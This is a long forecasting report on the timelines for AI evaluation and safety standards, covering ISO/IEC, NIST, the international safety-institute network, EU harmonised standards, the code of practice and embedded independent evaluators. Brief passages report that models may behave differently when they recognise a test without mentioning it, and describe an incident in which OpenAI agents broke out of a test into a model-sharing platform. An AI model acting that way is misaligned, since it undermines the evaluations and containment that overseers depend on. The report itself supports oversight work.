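Laws are unlikely to require a particular tool or messaging protocol, because companies already gain by adopting one, and a rule written around the November 2025 version of MCP would have been out of date within eight months. A mandate for an identity standard is more likely. Courts and regulators will have to consider who pays for the €400 room whether or not a standard exists, and Thomas Hardjono told the July meeting that the American Bar Association was interested in how to assign liability for agents. If the IETF publishes an identity standard, a reasonable guess is a one-in-five chance that a government will require it or reward its use. With the usual gap of 3.4 years from publication to a first deadline, the standard would then gain legal force in early 2034.

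## Forecast for AI evaluation standards

Evaluation standards are harder to write than agent protocols and spread less easily, but committees can settle some parts much sooner than others.

### What committees can settle early

Suppose two laboratories give their models the same 200 chemistry questions, and one model gets 50% right and the other 55%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is 3.5 points for each score (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200)) and 5 points for the gap. The gap is only as large as its standard error, so it is weak evidence that the second model knows more chemistry. A committee could require a margin of error with every score without first agreeing on which answers are dangerous. NIST has already published a statistical method for this in AI 800-3 and illustrated it with 22 leading models and three public benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring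 rule).

Committees can also agree on how to use the questions. Testers usually try several prompts on a model, and if they choose the best one using the same questions they report on, the score comes out too high. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and 20–30% for the final score. That leaves 40 to 60 of the 200 chemistry questions for the final score, and with 50 the standard error doubles to 7 points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more, so a standard would do better to set a minimum number.

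A committee can similarly list what every report must include, such as the model version, the settings, whether the safeguards were on and what the evaluator was allowed to see. It can also bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they test.

Deciding which test shows a dangerous capability is much harder. One approach is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with, for example, an internet search. In a hypothetical study, 10 of 75 novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with AI help and 5 of 75 complete it without. The success rate is twice as high with AI, but if the AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in six. A larger study would settle whether the effect is real, but someone would still have to decide whether an increase from 1 in 15 to 2 in 15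 is acceptable.

A low score may not mean much either, because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. The NAAIMES guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Where the work stands

ISO/IEC's AI committee is writing a series of standards on testing AI, numbered 42119. ISO published part 2, an overview, in November 2025 (ISO, 2025). It applies an existing software-testing series to AI and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. ISO's catalogue data include a date of 6 June 2022, which may mark the start of the project. If so, the project took 3.4 years, almost the same as the IETF median.

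The other parts are less advanced. Part 3, on checking that a system meets its requirements, was still a draft in 2026. ISO (2026) lists it as draft 3.2, which suggests that it needed a second ballot. ISO registered part 7, on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), on 15 April 2025. Part 8 covers systems that turn text prompts into text, including how to interpret and document the results. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at the registration stage, with a working draft. Part 8 builds on part 7, so a delay to part 7 could hold up part 8.

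MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, is helping to write part 8, which it says covers what makes a benchmark useful. It also says part 3 cites its benchmarks as examples, but citing them is much weaker than requiring developers to use them.

NIST can publish faster because it doesn't need a vote of national delegations. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI) released a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Comments closed on 31 March, but the NAAIMES guidance still cited the first draft in July. In August NIST published a framework to help organisations design their own tests (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026). *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),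 where "SI" means super intelligence, followed on 24 November. These guides are voluntary, and by the definitions used here they are specifications that a standards body could adopt.

| Work | Start or first draft | Stage reached | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2, overview of testing | Possibly June 2022 | Published November 2025 | None known |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3, verification and validation | Not known | Draft, 2026 | Probably a second ballot |
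| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red teaming | April 2025 | Registered project | None known |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, text systems | By June 2026 | Registered, working draft | None known |
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmark testing | January 2026 | Draft, comments closed in March | No final text by July |
| NIST AI 200-2, design of tests | August 2026 | Draft, comments closed in October | None known |
| NIST SP 2400-801, uplift | November 2026 | Draft, comments open to 22 February 2027 | None yet |
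| NAAIMES, automated tests | February 2026, when announced | Published July 2026 | None |

### The safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It counts as a standards body because governments use it to agree on shared technical rules.

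UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists what members agreed on after meeting in San Diego. Evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and give uncertainty estimates. Participants did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, how to test whole systems rather than models, or what to keep secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, partly answers the last question by asking evaluators to explain why they built a test and which uses the results apply to. The Canadian institute would still withhold material such as data on chemical weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

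The network finished its first guidance in July, on the schedule it had announced in February, partly because it kept the subject narrow. The guidance covers existing automated tests and leaves out agents, red teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The members plan to work on agents next.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that ISO/IEC is too slow for a fast-moving field because it typically revises a standard only every five years. It compares three groups of countries that could write standards instead. According to the paper, a small group of like-minded governments is best suited to setting safety thresholds because it can move quickly and has the expertise, though other countries may not accept the result. The network has nearly the same members as that group, with Kenya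 added and Germany and Italy missing. So far it has written about method but not thresholds.

### Why a named test goes out of date

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That rise took 13 months, about a third of the 3.3 years a typical IETF standard takes.

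If a committee had started work in October 2025 on a rule requiring extra checks for any agent that completes 10% of the projects, it would publish in early 2029 at the median pace. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of 27. If they grew at a steady rate, the best agent passed 10% around April 2026 and will pass 90% around September 2027. On that trend, nearly every leading agent would be over the limit when the rule came out, and the test would barely distinguish between them. The trend rests on only two data points, but growth would have to slow sharply for the rule to be useful.

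A rule about how to choose tests stays useful longer than one that names specific benchmarks. For example, a rule to choose tests that leading models neither almost entirely fail nor almost entirely pass would have applied equally well in 2025 and 2026. Steunebrink (2026) recommends this kind of difficulty range in *How to Create a Benchmark* and reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find flaws, such as unreliable automatic graders, test environments that agents can exploit, and questions that have leaked into training data. A standard that named one of these benchmarks would lock in its flaws until the next revision.

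Keeping the questions secret would slow the ageing of AI tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that scores models on data their developers have never seen, starting with models that handle images and text. But outsiders cannot check a secret test, so they have to trust whoever runs it.

Under a standard for test methods, a developer can still choose whichever valid test makes its system look best, so the standard depends on independent people choosing the tests.

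### Practice set by contract

In the past few months, developers have started to settle the terms for independent evaluators in private contracts. As recently as August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, described outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, to be used where appropriate.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether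 it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its protocol covers scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, waiting periods and publication. The pilots are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

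OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. He found it plausible that the pilot meets the weaker White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

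The case for putting evaluators inside the company comes from the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A standard written in 2024 might well have covered only finished models. In this respect the contracts are ahead of anything ISO/IEC has under way.

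The two companies' agreements with METR could become a standard, the way the chip makers' private deal led to 802.11n. Both companies had to settle many of the same issues, including scope, redaction and publication, and METR works at both, so it can compare the terms and press for the better ones. The White House Accord adds some pressure for a standard because someone will eventually have to decide which evaluators count as independent.

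But the chip makers needed their products to work together, and Anthropic doesn't need OpenAI's contract to match its own. Each company chooses its evaluators, and an evaluator that depends on the company for access has some reason to keep it happy. If customers and governments accept these arrangements, neither company has much reason to ask for a common rule that might be stricter.

The contracts seem more likely to lead to a standard for evaluators' access and independence than to one for danger thresholds. Evaluators working in a company's offices can read its internal records and publish a reasoned judgement about risk, as METR is supposed to do at Anthropic. That makes agreed thresholds seem less urgent, but it leaves the public relying on the evaluators' judgement.

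### Forecast for method, reporting and access

The forecast for method is about when a standards body will publish rules that go beyond the network's July guidance on running and reporting tests. This could happen by two main routes.

The first forecast is for the network's planned guidance on agents. The network published its first guidance 20 months after it was founded. The new guidance can draw on that text, but testing agents also means judging their reliability, the software around them and the sealed environments they run in. Counting from July 2026, the estimated 25% date is July 2027 (one year), the 50% date is March 2028 (20 months) and the 75% date is November 2029 (3.3 years, the IETF median). The chance that the guidance never comes out is 30%, because the work depends on governments that have already renamed the network and changed its focus once.

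The second route is ISO/IEC 42119-8. Its start date is uncertain, but November 2025 is a reasonable middle guess because the standard has a later number than part 7, which ISO registered in April 2025, and was on the programme by June 2026. The original figures for a procedural standard still apply: 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2 years, with a 40% chance of never appearing. Counting from November 2025, those durations give November 2027, March 2029 and January 2030.

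The network has about a 53% chance (0.75 × 0.70) of having published by January 2030, and ISO/IEC has about a 45% chance (0.75 × 0.60). If the two were independent, the chance that at least one has published would be 74% (1 − 0.47 × 0.55). A loss of interest among governments would make both less likely to publish, so 65% is more realistic.

Wide use means that about half of the leading developers' published evaluations follow the standard. The usual figures for an evaluation standard to reach wide use are 4, 7.5 and 15 years after publication. Figures of 3, 5 and 11 years, with a 40% chance of never reaching wide use, seem fairer here because a few evaluators do much of the outside testing and METR already works inside two of the largest developers. Counted from March 2028, the dates are 2031, 2033 and 2039. The overall chance of wide use is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%.

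No standards body is known to have started work on a standard for evaluators' access and independence. The first OpenAI pilots end in early 2027, so a start in January 2028 would leave time to compare them. Working practice would exist by then, so the figures for a specification already in use apply (1.0, 2.3 and 4.2 years). With a 60% chance that a body takes up the subject and a 60% chance that it then publishes, the overall chance of a published standard is 36%.

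### Forecast for danger thresholds

No project in the table above aims to produce an agreed danger threshold, a published text in which a standards body names a capability, a way to measure it and the result at which a model counts as dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a test meant to help US agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. A test like this can provide the measurement, but agencies still need to agree on which scores are cause for concern.

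A threshold based on uplift would last longer than one based on a score on a single test. The committee would then have to compare every model with the same baseline, because comparing each one only with its predecessor would allow the same predicate creep as in medical devices.

A committee would probably want a settled way to measure uplift before it starts work on a standard that sets limits on risk. NIST's comment period ends in February 2027, so January 2028 is an early but possible start. The estimates for how long such a standard would take are 3.5, 5.3 and 8.2 years, which give publication dates of July 2031, April 2033 and March 2036. The estimated chance that a standards body opens such a project is 50%, and 40% of such projects publish, so the overall chance of a published standard is 20%.

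Without a law, only 40% of published thresholds would reach wide use, which brings the overall chance of a threshold being published and widely used down to 8%. A legal requirement would raise that chance to 16%, and the EU's AI Act is the most likely source of such a requirement.

| Original estimates | 25% | 50% | 75% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method and reporting: network guidance on agents | July 2027 | March 2028 | November 2029 | 30% |
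| Method and reporting: ISO/IEC 42119-8 | November 2027 | March 2029 | January 2030 | 40% |
| Method and reporting: wide use | March 2031 | March 2033 | March 2039 | 58% |
| Evaluator access and independence: publication | January 2029 | April 2030 | March 2032 | 64% |
| Danger thresholds: publication | July 2031 | April 2033 | March 2036 | 80% |
| Danger thresholds: wide use without a law | April 2041 | April 2048 | April 2063 | 92% |

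The dates in the last row are too distant to plan around, and the 92% matters more.

A single government can set a threshold for itself much sooner. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models on 3 August 2026, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it had not disclosed the document or its metrics. Other countries and companies cannot follow a threshold until they can see it.

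## Forecast for AI safety standards

The EU's AI Act is the most clearly dated example of how long safety standards take when a law depends on them. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies that sell such software must manage its risks, keep logs and let people oversee it, but the Act states these requirements only in general terms.

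Harmonised standards supply the details. Once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities have to presume that a company following it complies with the law, and the Commission explains that the burden of proving otherwise falls on them. Without a standard, a company has to show that its own reading of the law is good enough, which usually takes more work and money.

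### The request and two missed deadlines

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives April 2025 as the first deadline. The two bodies missed it, and the Commission extended it to August 2025. They missed that date too, and then aimed for the end of 2026.

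People close to the work disagree about the cause of the delay. In November 2025, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical experts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee writing the standards, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), has hundreds of experts from 35 countries. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates there over working methods and who may take part. Smith also thinks the regulator asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down, and adds that one might expect AI to be harder to standardise than cement, whose main European standard has been under revision for over a decade.

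Smith's explanation fits the risk management draft best. In 2024 the group writing the draft set up a team on risk acceptability, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). At the end of 2025 the group was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. More experts might have answered those requests sooner, but a shortage of experts does not explain why there were so many.

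The early start also caused delay. The request came before the law was final, and for a while ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was an obvious candidate for one of the ten areas. It came out in December 2023. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that the two used "risk" in fundamentally different senses. A company can manage the risks to its own business well and still sell software that unfairly rejects applicants. JTC 21 therefore opened a new project on quality management in 2024, about a year after the request.

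### The shortcut of October 2025

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC handed six late drafts to a small group and agreed that a draft could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. In that case, they said, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

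Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. The postponement of comments is the stronger ground for that objection. If a consumer group found during the enquiry that a draft let companies delete logs too soon, its comment might change nothing until the second edition, although companies could already claim the legal benefit of the first. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that the measures are temporary.

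So far, the shortcut has not produced the standards on time. The November 2025 plan was to send one draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to enquiry on 23 January 2026, but the committee split it into three. The part on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to enquiry in May, about four months late. The part on human oversight came out for comment in Germany on 7 August, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The drafts might have been even later without the small group, but nobody can observe that.

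### One finished standard

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one of the set that a company can use to claim the legal benefit. It describes the procedures, responsibilities and records that a provider of AI systems needs. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and the formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so this standard did not use the shortcut. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The Parliament's researchers confirm the October citation and describe the other standards as still in development.

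| Area in the request | Document | Plan in late 2025 | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Enquiry under way | Cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry in January 2026 | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Enquiry in January 2026 | German enquiry closed in October 2026 |
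| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry in January 2026 | In development |
| Accuracy; robustness (two areas) | One joint draft | Enquiry in February 2026 | In development |
| Data quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Full redraft by Christmas 2025 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development |

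Document numbers come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July. "In development" covers any unfinished standard, so some of these drafts may have reached their enquiry since. The cybersecurity team had to start redrafting because the Commission found that the earlier text would not qualify for citation.

The risk management draft comes closest of the set to a safety standard in the strict sense. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national bodies in May 2026, just over two years after the project began. A team worked on exactly this question for two years, but according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the acceptable levels. A seller of applicant-ranking software would have to decide how often its product may wrongly reject a qualified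 person, record that limit and keep to it. A competitor could choose twice the rate and still follow the standard.

### The law moves instead

Duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start depend on whether the standards and other support were ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July, nine days before the first duties would have applied.

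The US regulator likewise postponed the CALEA wiretap deadline. In both cases the standards body's lateness did not hurt the companies, because they received more time. That weakens the next deadline, since companies that want a delay have seen that a late standard can get them one.

EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its legal effect. At that speed, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be usable on 2 December 2027. The drafts on risk management and logging have a good chance of meeting that date. Drafts that have not reached enquiry would need to skip the formal vote or go faster in some other way. According to its *Webinar 2 'The EN Development Process'* (2026), CEN-CENELEC is shortening its voting phases for European standards in general, which may save some weeks.

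### Who is in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it held no list of the experts' employers and that drafts become part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites them. It also pointed to a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Some of the "independents" could be consultants who do not name their clients, which was part of the complaint.

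The inquiry led to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. The Ombudsman's request does not bind the Commission, but if the Commission acts on it, more outsiders will read the drafts and object to them. At the IETF, this was associated with more revisions and longer development times. But disclosure could also prevent a worse delay. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard after its citation, and the Commission can then withdraw it. This is more likely to happen to a standard that people already distrust.

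### Setting the EU against the base rate

| Step | Date | Years from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Request to CEN and CENELEC | May 2023 | 0 |
| Publication of the AI Act | July 2024 | 1.1 |
| First deadline | April 2025 | 1.9 |
| Second deadline | August 2025 | 2.3 |
| First enquiry opens (EN 18286) | October 2025 | 2.4 |
| EN 18286 published | July 2026 | 3.1 |
| EN 18286 cited | October 2026 | 3.4 |
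| First high-risk duties | December 2027 | 4.5 |
| Remaining high-risk duties | August 2028 | 5.2 |

The Commission's first deadline required all ten standards to be finished as quickly as the fastest quarter of RFCs in Huitema's 2018 sample. Even if each standard had a 90% chance of being on time, and the chances were independent, there would have been only a 35% chance of all ten being on time (0.9¹⁰).

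The first standard arrived 3.1 years after the request, close to the IETF median. The match is partly luck, because the two periods are measured from different events. JTC 21 had adopted the quality management project by September 2024, so the standard itself took about two years, near the fast end of the IETF range. Most of the remaining time passed before anyone had a project to work on.

In February 2025, the European Commission requested standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That standard took 1.8 years from the request, against 3.1 for AI. But the Commission sent the cybersecurity request after its law was final, and the AI request before. Counted from each law's publication, both first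 standards took almost exactly two years.

The AI standards do not look unusually slow, counting from when the legal text is settled. Both of these first standards are also the easy kind. The cybersecurity one sets out general principles, and more than 30 other cybersecurity standards, many of them for particular products, are still to come. Two years is a fair estimate for a general procedure that a law depends on, but not for the full set of standards.

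### A code in nine months

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, when no standard for them existed. According to the Parliament's researchers, the Commission has still not asked for one. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice that tells developers how to meet the duties. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

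Independent experts chosen by the AI Office began drafting the code on 30 September 2024 and published it on 10 July 2025. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and other participants commented on the drafts. The code was ten weeks late, but it took just over nine months, about a quarter of the median time for an RFC. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code within weeks. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

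The code was written quickly because its drafters did not need consensus. The chairs listened to objections and then decided. The Act let the Commission impose its own rules if they failed, so a developer that dragged out the argument risked getting worse rules. The Commission has a similar power to write "common specifications" for high-risk systems, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use that power at that stage, so JTC 21 faced no such threat.

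Producing the code quickly had drawbacks. Following it does not bring the presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can give. Like the European risk management draft, it leaves each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It also needs interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out on 28 October, almost 16 months after the code. It covers only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for severe risks, and it finds the greatest need for clarification in the first of that commitment's three measures, which separates four jobs. At a developer worried about biological misuse, for example, one manager might own the risk, another team monitor it, a board committee oversee them, and internal auditors check that the arrangement works.

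By the definitions used here, the code is a specification, since no standards body approved it. But most leading developers have signed it, which is what a standard for frontier models (the most capable ones) would need most. Enforcement has also begun. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the gap above it

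ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 14001 for the environment. It requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibility, assess risks and keep improving, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. Formal work on the standard started in about 2020 or 2021 and took roughly three years, close to ISO's estimate for a typical standard. Anthropic, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business had certificates by early 2025.

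A certificate shows that a company has a working process, but it would not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model if that process allowed the release. In 2025, ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors. These requirements make certificates more comparable but do not change what a certificate covers.

None of the main projects on the Luxembourg list sets rules for catastrophic risk from frontier models. The nearest are a guide to risks in generative AI, a format for reporting incidents and a series on functional safety, which deals with failures in equipment such as machines and vehicles. European work on the subject may have to wait. On 30 September 2025 the CEN and CENELEC boards postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested drafts reach public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*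 (2025). The European committee is already years behind on ten areas, so it is unlikely to take on another.

Some American states have passed AI laws that refer to standards without waiting for new ones. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they incorporate national and international standards. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, defendants can use compliance with NIST's risk profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework, as part of a defence against liability. Colorado's 2024 law named ISO/IEC 42001, though the state postponed the law before it took effect.

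These laws quickly give existing management standards some legal weight. In Texas, that came about two years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, if a court accepts the standard as a recognised framework. But the laws create little demand for stricter standards. A Californian developer can comply by explaining how it uses existing standards, and a law that accepts several frameworks gives companies no reason to help write a stricter one.

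In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the UN secretary-general asked for a global framework within a year, and the UK prime minister proposed an international compact on human control of AI. None of the three sets technical rules. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the Paris Call has no deadlines or common risk limits.

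### Forecast for management-system standards

Both main texts have been published, so the remaining step is wide use, which for EN 18286 means use by about half of the companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU. The usual figures for a standard with a legal mandate are 5, 7 and 9 years from publication. The first legal duties apply 1.4 years after EN 18286 was published, two years sooner than the median of 3.4 years in the telecom cases. Subtracting two years from each figure gives July 2029, July 2031 and July 2033.

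The chance of never reaching wide use rises from 20% to 30% because following a harmonised standard is voluntary. Small companies may prefer to write their own documentation, and large ones may adapt systems they already have. Another postponement would push all three dates back.

The date when half of firms will have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to forecast because it depends on which firms are counted. The standard may already be in wide use among the largest developers and cloud companies, but adoption by half of all firms that use AI is very far off. After more than 20 years, ISO 14001 still covered only a small share of eligible firms.

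### Forecast for the full European set

The set is complete when the Commission has cited a standard for each of the ten areas. Risk management should come earlier than most. Its 25% date is late April 2027, which adds EN 18286's 349 days to the start of the risk management enquiry in May 2026. Germany consulted on its own edition from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Counting the same 349 days from 11 September gives the 50% date, August 2027. The 75% date of June 2028 allows for a second enquiry.

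The full set of standards will be complete only when the slowest one is finished. The calculation starts from the middle of 2024 because most of the projects with known dates began that year. For an even chance that all nine open areas are finished by a given date, each would need a 93% chance of being finished by then if the areas were independent, but only a 50% chance if they all finished at the same time. They share experts, a committee and a reviewer at the Commission, so the right figure is somewhere in between, and 75% is a reasonable compromise.

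The 50% date for the set is therefore the 75% date for a single procedural standard. That date is September 2028, 4.2 years after mid-2024, and adding three months for citation gives December 2028. By the same reasoning, the 25% date for the set uses the single standard's median of 3.3 years, which gives January 2028. The 75% date of January 2031 is a judgement, because the slowest of nine drafts can take almost any length of time.

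There is also a 25% chance that the set is never complete. A 3% chance of failure for each of the nine standards would give about the same figure (1 − 0.97⁹ = 24%). The Commission might write its own specification for a missing area, or the EU might amend the Act again and remove the need for one.

On these figures, there is less than a one-in-five chance that a seller of applicant-ranking software will have the full set of standards when its duties begin in December 2027 (a 25% chance by January 2028 if the set is ever completed, multiplied by the 75% chance that it is). More likely, it will have standards for quality management, risk management and logging, and will have to work out how to meet its other duties from the Act and the Commission's guidance.

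### Forecast for catastrophic risk from frontier models

A consensus standard here means a text from a standards body that sets out what developers must do about risks on the scale that California's law describes. It could take two forms, one much more likely than the other.

A procedural standard would require a developer to identify such risks, test for them, name the people responsible and set its own limits. The code of practice and the developers' published safety frameworks already contain most of the material. The forecast for agent protocols is a year shorter than the ordinary one because they started from existing specifications that working software had shown to be effective. Nobody has comparably shown that a procedure prevents catastrophe, so the ordinary figures of 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2 years apply here.

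No standards body is known to have started work on the subject. January 2028 is a plausible start date, since the pause on new European projects should have ended by then and ISO/IEC will have finished some of its current work. If the project then took 24, 39 or 50 months, the standard would be published in January 2030, April 2031 or March 2032. The chance that a standards body takes up the subject is about 60%, and 60% of such projects lead to a published standard, so the overall chance of a published standard is about 36%.

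The chance that the subject is taken up is only 60%, even after a year of serious incidents, because the code of practice is the best draft for such a standard but also the best reason not to write one. The Commission can revise the code in months, whereas a request to CEN and CENELEC would take years and reopen every argument with a larger group of people. The best reason to make the request is the presumption of conformity, which developers want and the code cannot give. If the Commission does ask, the standard could gain legal force within months of publication, as EN 18286 did. This might happen in half of the cases where a standard is published, which makes the overall chance of a standard with legal force 18%.

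A standard with limits would set the level of risk at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. It first needs an agreed danger threshold, which the forecast for evaluation standards put at a 20% chance, with dates of July 2031, April 2033 and March 2036. Allowing another year to settle what a developer must do when its model crosses the threshold gives July 2032, April 2034 and March 2037. If a threshold is agreed, the chance that it leads to such a rule is perhaps about three-quarters, which makes the overall chance 15%.

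The European record is a reason to keep that figure low. JTC 21 did not set a level of acceptable risk for products such as recruitment software, even though it had a legal mandate, a deadline and a team working on the question, and courts had dealt with the harms for decades. A committee on frontier models would have to set a level for events that have never happened, and the limit would bind the few companies that understand the technology.

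| Original estimates | 25% | 50% | 75% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286: wide use | July 2029 | July 2031 | July 2033 | 30% |
| European risk management standard: citation | April 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 | 10% |
| Full European set: citation in all ten areas | January 2028 | December 2028 | January 2031 | 25% |
| Frontier catastrophic risk, procedure only: publication | January 2030 | April 2031 | March 2032 | 64% |
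| Frontier catastrophic risk, with limits: publication | July 2032 | April 2034 | March 2037 | 85% |
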